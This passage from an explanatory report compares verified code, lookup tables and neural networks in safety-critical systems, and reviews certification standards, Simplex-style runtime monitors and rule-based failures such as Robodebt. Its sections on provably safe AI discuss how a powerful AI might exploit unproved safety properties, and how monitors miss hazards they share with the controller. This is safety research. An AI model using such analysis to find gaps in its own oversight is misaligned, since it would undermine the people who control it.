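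Engineers can also compress the table without using a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a diagram that tests one binary digit of the input at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answers. The system has five tables, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks that cover the same table.

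The resulting program has about 1.5 million lines of C, too many to check by reading. But Boniol and colleagues ran it on every entry in the tables, and it gave the right advice each time. Because the tables are finite, this test amounts to a proof that the code matches them.

The networks matched the table much less closely. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92% to 99% of the states where its advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advises a turn. These disagreements have little effect on average fidelity because most states need no turn. The 2018 claim of equal performance could still be true, since a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts as a disagreement but may prevent a collision.

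The diagrams also make properties easy to check. The verifier combines the diagram with the property and looks for any state that violates it. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017, four failed on at least one of the exact tables. For instance, the table doesn't always advise a strong right turn for an intruder approaching from the left if the previous advice was already a right turn. Katz and colleagues had tested this property on a single network, which covers only one previous advice, so the two results are compatible. (Two of the four failed properties originally concerned scores, which the diagrams don't store, so those comparisons are less direct.)

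Every violation that Boniol and colleagues found was also in the original table. Either the table has faults or the properties don't describe what it should do, and no verification tool can determine which. That is a question of validation, and it arises for the table, the networks and the code.

Leaving out the scores made the code smaller but limits it to one intruder at a time, because ACAS Xu needs the scores to choose its advice when there are several intruders.

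### How far network verification reached in 2026

The competition's other problems show how well the tools work on larger networks. To solve most of them, a tool must either prove that small changes to an image can't change the label the network gives it or find a counterexample.

| Networks | Problems solved by the winning tool |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
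| Two networks that sort images into 100 classes | 160 of 200 |
| Six image networks trained to make proofs easier | 38 of 60 |
| Two small vision transformers | 123 of 200 |
| Three traffic-sign networks | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

These percentages aren't typical success rates, because the people who proposed the problems removed many easy ones. The six networks in the third row came from a larger test of 60,000 problems, and the winning tool ran out of time on only 5% of those. The VGG-16 result shows that size alone doesn't prevent a proof if the property is narrow enough.

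Networks that are easier to prove things about can be less accurate. One of the six networks labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the right label for 66.0% even if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the right label for 35.5%.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are still difficult to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. But the proposers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time without proving anything could also have got a perfect score. ACT may have a better method, but its score on these problems isn't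 enough to show that.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, never did, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote code from informal prompts. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

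### No formula for a pedestrian

A carmaker would like to prove that its vision network never causes the car to hit a pedestrian. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is near" is a condition on one of the inputs, but a camera supplies only pixels. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, which is why developers train networks for this job.

The carmaker could replace the network with code and read it, but would still have no specification to check it against. Verifiers therefore settle for proving robustness, for example that slight changes to a photograph of a pedestrian don't change the label the network gives it. Such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks different from anyone in the test photographs.

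Engineers can get further by splitting the system. A network lists the objects around the car, and a separate rule decides when to brake. If the car travels at speed v and can slow down at rate a, it needs a distance of

v² ÷ (2a)

to stop, plus a margin for reaction time. At 14 metres per second with braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is 14 metres. An engineer can prove that the rule brakes early enough for every pedestrian on the list, assuming that the distances are right. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the network left off the list.

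Another approach is to model the camera. One set of competition problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading, so that they could state properties in terms of those two quantities. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the results apply only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture something else, such as a puddle or a parked vehicle.

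### The price of a proof for code

Operating-system kernels are better suited to proof than vision systems, because people can specify exactly what each kernel operation should do. A kernel controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use, so a fault in it can defeat every other protection. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed a small kernel called seL4, proved that the kernel's C code follows a formal specification.

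The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and none of its 600 lines of assembly code. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design, new tools and research, took about 25 person-years. A later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to the rules that govern what each program may access.

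At the same ratio, a million lines of code would take over 3,000 person-years. This estimate is probably too high, because a second project could reuse the tools and methods, but few companies could pay for even a tenth of that work. People who say that code can be verified often mean that it could be, given enough time and money.

### Language models that write the proofs

Language models could reduce the effort of proving code correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean that a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications for three verification languages. Models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The three sets contain different problems, so the differences in success rate don't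 come only from the languages.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny benchmark rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to a thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every problem that at least one of the tested models solved, while the best single model solved about 89%. The benchmark supplies the program and its specification, and the model only fills in missing hints that the verifier needs. The results therefore don't show whether a model could write proofs inside a large codebase or repair a bad specification. Models have improved since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

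An 18% failure rate in Dafny is less worrying than it would be for ordinary generated code, because the verifier rejects wrong proofs and the model can try again. Failures cause delays but don't put unproved code into use. In the *Compiled AI* experiment, by contrast, only a comparison with correct answers revealed the faulty programs.

The specification can still be too weak. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A verifier would accept a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list meets this specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

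### What testing can't reach

Without a proof, developers have to rely largely on testing and experience. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn).

If a system fails at a constant rate of 3/n per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in n hours can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

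A component would need about three billion hours without a failure to support a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours, a figure used in aviation for catastrophic failures. One unit would take over 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 units running continuously would take 34 years. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever developers change the software. Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, those tests would support a claim of no more than one failure per 500,000 encounters, and only if the simulated encounters resembled real ones.

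The calculation is the same for code and networks because it doesn't depend on how the component works. The design of code gives engineers more evidence. If a bank's rule holds payments above €5,000 to new payees, an engineer can see that payments of €6,000 and €7,000 follow the same path, so a few tests near the limit cover all amounts. Reviewers can also trace each line to a requirement and question any line that has none. With a network, a successful test of one payment gives little assurance about another, because different units may be active.

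However, design evidence, such as a review that finds no fault in a program, doesn't produce a failure rate like "one failure per billion hours". A proof covers every case in the specification, but people can usually learn only from experience how often real situations fall outside it. The next section covers how certification rules deal with this.

### The case for running only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make proof a condition for running powerful AI. Under their proposal, neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then turn these into conventional code with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. The plan does not allow AI to write the program that checks the proofs.

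Tegmark and Omohundro's best argument is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for one widely used proof system is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even an opaque system could supply a proof for each action it recommends, in which case nobody would have to replace the network.

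They also expect converted code to perform as well as the network. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights gradually, whereas a search through possible programs has no such guidance. They argue that this advantage no longer matters once training is over. This seems right if the network has learned a compact algorithm, as some of the small networks that MIPS converted had. But a network may instead have learned a huge number of special cases. Even the ACAS Xu table, which has five possible answers, needed 1.5 million lines of exact code.

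Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that this is the "only path" to controllable AI is weaker. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. A true property of a finite machine does have a proof, if only by going through every state. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. For one property, Reluplex gave no answer on four networks, which left open whether the property held. The argument also applies to networks running on finite computers, so it gives no reason to prefer code. They actually prefer code for a practical reason, which is that the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify.

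They accept that some parts of their plan don't exist yet. They also put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with goals that are easier to specify, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. Some of their other examples are much harder to specify. They want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before running, but nobody has a formula that separates dangerous DNA from harmless DNA, which is the same problem as in the pedestrian example.

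### Guaranteed Safe AI and its world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The definition doesn't require replacing a network with code, so a network could qualify if someone could verify it. The toy Pong proof described earlier is an example, with equations for the ball's motion as the world model.

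The most serious objection is that the proof depends on the world model being right. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and the developers are 99% sure that it is. The guarantee doesn't apply if the model is wrong, so the overall limit is about one in a hundred, however good the proof. To become more confident in the model, developers have to compare it with observations, which has the same limits as testing.

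Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs to describe the world only in as much detail as the specification and the intended use require, and that it can err on the side of caution where it is uncertain. A model for a self-driving car could assume that any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment. This assumption is easier to defend than a precise prediction of what pedestrians do, but a car that had to be safe under it might hardly move in a busy street. The approach therefore looks most promising where a cautious model still lets the system do useful work, as with a robot arm in a fenced area.

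A proof also depends on physical assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as specified, so someone who can tamper with the chip can bypass the proof's guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. They list provably reliable sensors and mathematical limits on modelling errors among the unsolved problems. They also admit that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so the wider system would have to survive losing some of its parts.

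The objection about scale has weakened most since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro named writing code and finding proofs as the two hardest steps. The vericoding results suggest that language models can now do both for many benchmark problems. But those problems already had formal specifications, and writing proofs faster doesn't produce a specification for a vision system or a chatbot.

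## Safety standards and designs in which code supervises a learned component

Software in aircraft, trains and industrial machines has to pass certification. Because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates, certifiers also examine how developers wrote the software. Most of their rules assume that a person wrote each line to meet a requirement, which gives makers of safety-critical products a reason to prefer code. Newer standards allow learned components under certain conditions, and they also allow a compromise in which a learned component performs the task and simple code can overrule it.

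### Tracing every line to a requirement

Aviation authorities, such as the FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union, approve airborne software mainly under a document called DO-178C. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), it sets out the development and verification work for software at five levels of criticality, from A (most) to E (least).

At the higher levels, developers break each requirement for the aircraft system into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally write code to meet them. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it or a line to the requirement it serves. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. If no test exercises a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't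 be there.

Level A software needs the strictest measure, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing this condition alone can change the outcome. Take an invented rule that warns the pilot if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Gear up | Below 500 feet | Landing flaps | Warning |
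|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would fail.

### Full coverage after one test

The code that runs a neural network is short, because it repeats the same weighted sum and comparison with zero for every unit. A single test of one of the ACAS Xu networks will usually make some units active and leave others inactive, so it exercises every line and both outcomes of the comparison, which is the only real decision in the code. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would leave code coverage at 100%, although the network's advice would be useless.

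Engineers could measure test coverage by a network's units instead of its lines of code, and ask for tests that switch each unit on and off. A handful of tests might achieve this, but the network's behaviour depends on combinations of active units, and there are far too many combinations to test. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), accepts coverage measures for a network's code but notes that adequate coverage of the possible inputs is hard to achieve.

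Lookup tables have a similar weakness. Tests can fully cover the few lines of code that read a table before anyone has looked at most of its entries. But each entry has a meaning, and engineers can check a finite table entry by entry, as Boniol and colleagues did for ACAS Xu.

Tracing requirements to their implementation is a more fundamental difficulty. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies a gap in certification that arises because developers can't easily map lines of code to requirements when a model has learned its behaviour. For example, no particular weight corresponds to the requirement "detect the runway". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study from the aviation community that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

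Another objection in the same paper is that learned models may give different outputs for the same input. This is true of language models that pick words at random, but it matters less for a network with fixed weights that steers or detects objects. TR 5469 notes that many AI systems are deterministic once training is over. Even if such a network gave the same answer every time a test was repeated, an engineer could still be unable to say which requirement a weight serves.

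### The general and railway standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, such as the circuit that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours.

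Engineers often cite the 2010 edition as discouraging AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the edition's guidance as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because developers may still use the technique if they justify it.

The entry is also narrower than that summary suggests. Its full name in the copy of the table in TR 5469 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it seems to concern AI that repairs faults, and applying it to every neural network is a loose reading of the text. The standard's ordinary techniques are probably a bigger obstacle. TR 5469 reviews each one and finds that coding standards are very difficult to apply to learned models and that formal verification of a whole AI system is hardly possible.

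A third edition is close. The final vote on IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is due to close on 13 November 2026. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published under the same title uses three classes of software from TR 5469:

| Class | Can existing safety standards handle it? | Treatment in the draft scope |
|---|---|---|
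| I | Yes | The standard applies |
| II | Partly, with additional methods that developers can identify | The standard applies together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No, and nobody knows suitable additional methods | Only the hardware that runs the software can have a SIL |

The classes depend on what engineers can show about a component, so a small network with a few meaningful inputs could be in a lower class than a large one that reads images.

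In April 2026, a European committee proposed an amendment to the railway software standard, EN 50716, to clear up misunderstandings about AI. The draft, *Railway Applications* (available from iTeh Standards), adds guidance but does not change the technical requirements or recommendations. The committee considered methods for verifying AI too immature to justify less restrictive rules.

The draft describes four problems that the committee isn't confident anyone can solve yet. Training data may leave out situations that occur in practice. Engineers can't tell how much of a trained model their tests cover. They also can't easily confirm that it learned the right function, and small changes to an input can cause it to produce a wrong output. The committee's claim that nobody can analyse the structure of trained software is too strong, given the proofs about ACAS Xu networks, but fair for most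 networks that process images.

The same draft states that the table restricting AI in a system's design doesn't directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. A railway supplier that follows the rules for such tools could therefore have a language model draft a signalling function and then put the function through the usual reviews and tests. Under the draft, suppliers should record the versions of any evolving models they use so that they can reproduce the work later. The draft therefore favours using a model once to generate code over running a model on the train.

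TR 5469 is stricter about generated code. It has a separate usage level, B1, for AI that only helps develop a function which then makes automated decisions. It gives no known set of methods for using class III AI in this way. It also describes a form of replacement in which people study a trained model and rewrite some of what it learned as traditional software.

### Standards that admit learned components

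Several standards bodies are writing rules for learned components that stay in the product. In early October 2026, most of this work was unfinished.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's specifications on AI trustworthiness | Aviation in the EU | First proposal issued in 2025, second planned for 2026 |
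| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All fields | Published in 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | All fields | In preparation |

The aviation standard has taken longest. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, started in 2019. Its August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still listed as a draft on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning for mid-2027, so a flight controller trained by trial and error will probably have to wait longer than a network trained on labelled images.

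ED-324 relies heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks. Development follows a W-shaped process in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. They can trace the second stage much as they would under the older standards, because the trained model precisely describes what the chip must compute. The gap in traceability is between the requirement and the model, where developers have to rely on evidence about the training data and on measured performance.

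ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) builds on the car industry's existing safety standard and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about data, testing and operation. EASA's proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its aim is systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable", as quoted in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

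TR 5469 describes the statistical evidence in most detail. Developers can't establish a hard upper limit on a network's error rate, but they can calculate a confidence limit if the test data resemble the data the network receives in use. TR 5469 suggests testing rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. That gives more information about those events, but the overall test score no longer equals the failure rate on the road.

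In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) considers how to verify and validate such subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question. The answer may depend on how low the failure rate must be. Under the testing bound from the previous section, SIL 1 would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which 100 machines could accumulate in about four months. SIL 4 would need 300 million hours, which would take 10,000 machines more than three years.

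So developers should have less reason to replace learned components in less critical functions once they can use the new standards. The standards do much less for the most critical functions. Some users also reject opaque systems regardless of their test results. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions.

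### Keeping the network out of the safety function

A developer can also avoid most of these demands by changing what the network is responsible for. TR 5469 sorts AI by use as well as by class. If a class III network makes decisions inside a safety function, TR 5469 identifies no suitable methods for assuring it. If the same network is outside the safety function and can't affect it (usage level D), the existing standards are enough, even if the network keeps learning in operation. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave the network unchanged and add a separate safety function in code.

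But a supervised network may not qualify for level D, because level C covers AI that isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act. Suppose a car's safety layer fails one in every 1,000 times it has to intervene, and the learned driver makes intervention necessary once every 1,000 hours. A dangerous failure then occurs about once every million hours. If an update makes the driver more aggressive and the safety layer has to intervene ten times as often, a dangerous failure occurs about once every 100,000 hours, even though the safety layer's code hasn't changed.

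The developer also has to limit how often the learned component behaves unsafely, which requires statistical evidence about the network. A certifier who examined only the code would miss this requirement. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover designs in which code supervises a learned component, since the scope of its first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes functions based on non-AI technology that keep an AI system safe.

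### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The Simplex architecture, a design for supervising untrusted controllers, was in use well before modern neural networks. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module watches the machine and hands control to a simpler baseline controller when danger approaches. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, but not the advanced controller. ASTM's practice F3269 describes much the same arrangement for aircraft, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function.

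The decision module has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. Before each step, the module checks whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after one more step under the advanced controller.

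In the braking example from the previous section, a car travelling at 14 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second and the learned driver might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, the car could cover another 1.4 metres and reach 14.2 metres per second. It would then need 14.4 metres to stop, so the backup has to take over about 15.8 metres from the obstacle rather than 14.

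*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Engineers can analyse one manoeuvre much more thoroughly than everything a pilot or a network might do.

The backup doesn't have to be explicit code. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the backup with checks at run time. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that should end in a safe state, and the decision module accepts a new step only if it can confirm that the sequence will end there. If the check fails, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft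 and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

This makes the safety proof depend on a small checking program and a model of how the aircraft move. It also weakens the argument for replacing the controllers themselves, because neither needs to be readable. The guarantee holds only if the aircraft start with a valid escape route and the model predicts their motion well enough.

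### Mobileye's minimum following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of formulas in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They define when a car is too close to another and must respond. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the rear car may keep accelerating at rate a during its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

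Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2, the rear car's braking 4 and the front car's braking 8 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative. During the response time, the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs 31² ÷ 8 = 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 30² ÷ 16 = 56.3 metres. The minimum distance is

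15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres.

An engineer can quickly verify code for this formula, but choosing the numbers to put in it is harder. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² reduces the minimum distance to 39 metres, which leaves little margin on a wet road. The longer distance is 2.6 seconds of driving, and other drivers may keep moving into such a gap. The formula also assumes that the front car can only brake, but a front car that hits a stationary lorry will stop sooner than the formula allows for.

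Some current driving systems combine a learned driver with rules in this way. Mobileye uses RSS to check the manoeuvres its planner proposes. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end neural network does the ordinary driving, and a conventional system runs alongside it as a safeguard.

### What the monitor can see

RSS needs the distance and speed of the car in front, and an automated car usually gets at least some of this information from learned perception. If the front car is travelling at 25 metres per second but the sensors report 30, the monitor calculates a required distance of 79 metres when the correct figure is 96. If the perception system misses the front car, the monitor cannot check the distance to it.

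A monitor that uses the same perception system as a learned driver adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose the driver makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these mistakes. If the monitor's failures are independent of the driver's, one mistake gets through every million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the mistakes happen because neither the driver nor the monitor can detect the hazard. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of all mistakes. One then gets through about every 92,000 hours, so the monitor reduces dangerous mistakes by a factor of about nine instead of 100.

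Independent sensing reduces this problem. A monitor can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising it as a pedestrian, so conventional code that measures distances with laser scanners can look for any obstacle above a certain size. *Perception Simplex*, a design for collision avoidance when object detection fails, takes this approach. It can't predict what the obstacle will do next and may brake for something harmless, but it may detect an object that the learned driver missed.

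Developers can also monitor the network itself and look for inputs unlike its training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when there are many inputs, and that classifiers often fail silently by giving a wrong answer with high confidence. It permits a second learned model as the monitor, but the developer then has to justify how independent the two models are. Using a learned monitor also gives up most of the advantages of simple code.

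### Where the backup can take over

Stopping is a poor backup for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. The pull-up manoeuvre in Auto GCAS protects against hitting the ground, but it isn't designed to avoid another aircraft above. For each hazard, engineers have to work out the states from which the backup can recover and ensure that it takes over before the machine leaves those states.

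Engineers can calculate in advance the states from which a backup controller can recover, but a single set that must hold in all conditions is usually small, so the backup takes over from the advanced controller early. Calculating the states during operation accounts for current conditions but needs more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches. Engineers analyse several backup controllers beforehand, and the system uses the results to work out each one's recoverable states as conditions change. Because the backup controllers can recover from different states, using several lets the advanced controller operate more freely.

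In the reported runs, the vehicle's sideways deviation stayed within its 1-metre limit. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average, less than 0.1% of the 50 milliseconds between control decisions. The slowest calculation took 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times the average. That is still well under 50 milliseconds, but a safety argument depends on the slowest possible case, and the paper calls for further study of the difference.

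*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using Simplex alongside testing and verification, particularly when complete verification of a learned system isn't feasible. This seems reasonable, because a backup can limit the effects of the advanced controller's mistakes in the states the backup covers, although it doesn't make the advanced controller trustworthy.

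### The cost of needless takeovers

A monitor that acts too early can cause accidents. Suppose it checks for danger ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in every million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, it will brake needlessly about every 28 hours. If real emergencies occur once every 10,000 hours, it will brake needlessly about 360 times for each real emergency. If one in 1,000 of these false alarms leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause roughly one collision for every three real emergencies.

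Faulty sensors make this worse, because a monitor that acts on a wrong reading may keep intervening, as the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX did. Suppressing false alarms is also dangerous. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had a built-in delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS explicitly ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They judged that pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

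TR 5469 warns that simple limits may constrain a learned component so tightly that it behaves like the limiter. If that happens, the developer might as well use the limiter alone.

Developers can estimate how often the monitor would take over needlessly before they give it any control. They can run it silently in ordinary driving, record each moment when it would have taken over, and have people judge whether it was right. In the example above, a few thousand hours would give a good estimate. Those hours would probably contain no real emergency, so the developers would still know little about how many hazards the monitor misses.

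## Accident and failure records of systems built on explicit rules

Systems built on explicit rules controlled aircraft, paid benefits and kept accounts long before anyone proposed such rules as a safer substitute for neural networks. Some failed badly enough for governments to investigate. The findings point to three kinds of failure: code that departs from its specification, a specification that is wrong for the situation, and people who rely on a program for something it can't support. Verification can catch only the first kind. Of the five cases below, only the Post Office's Horizon system failed mainly because of wrong code.

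### Averaged wages in Australia and Michigan

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The welfare department could get people's yearly income from tax records, but benefits depended on fortnightly income. The scheme often divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the department then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits.

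In a hypothetical example of the failure, a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then studies for half a year on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight.

| | July to December, working | January to June, studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
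| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$200 |

On the averaged figures, she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, but in fact she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, and a program that did it would pass any check against its specification, but the method assumes steady earnings all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

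Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to refund what people had paid, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

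Michigan's unemployment agency made nearly the same mistake with quarterly wages. Its automated system, MiDAS, decided whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, they would seem to have earned $400 every week, including the weeks for which they had truthfully reported no wages.

The agency later rechecked its fraud findings in stages.

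| Results published | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | 70% |

The 93% figure made the news, for instance in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts, which come from 53,633 cases the automated system flagged between October 2013 and August 2015. The 70% is a better overall figure because it covers many more cases, though WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) notes that the review behind it looked only at people who hadn't appealed.

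A reversal also doesn't prove that the person was honest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the interim reversals to wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. Staff reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of these people may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency had accused them of fraud without the evidence to show it.

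### A flight-control rule with one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control code called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

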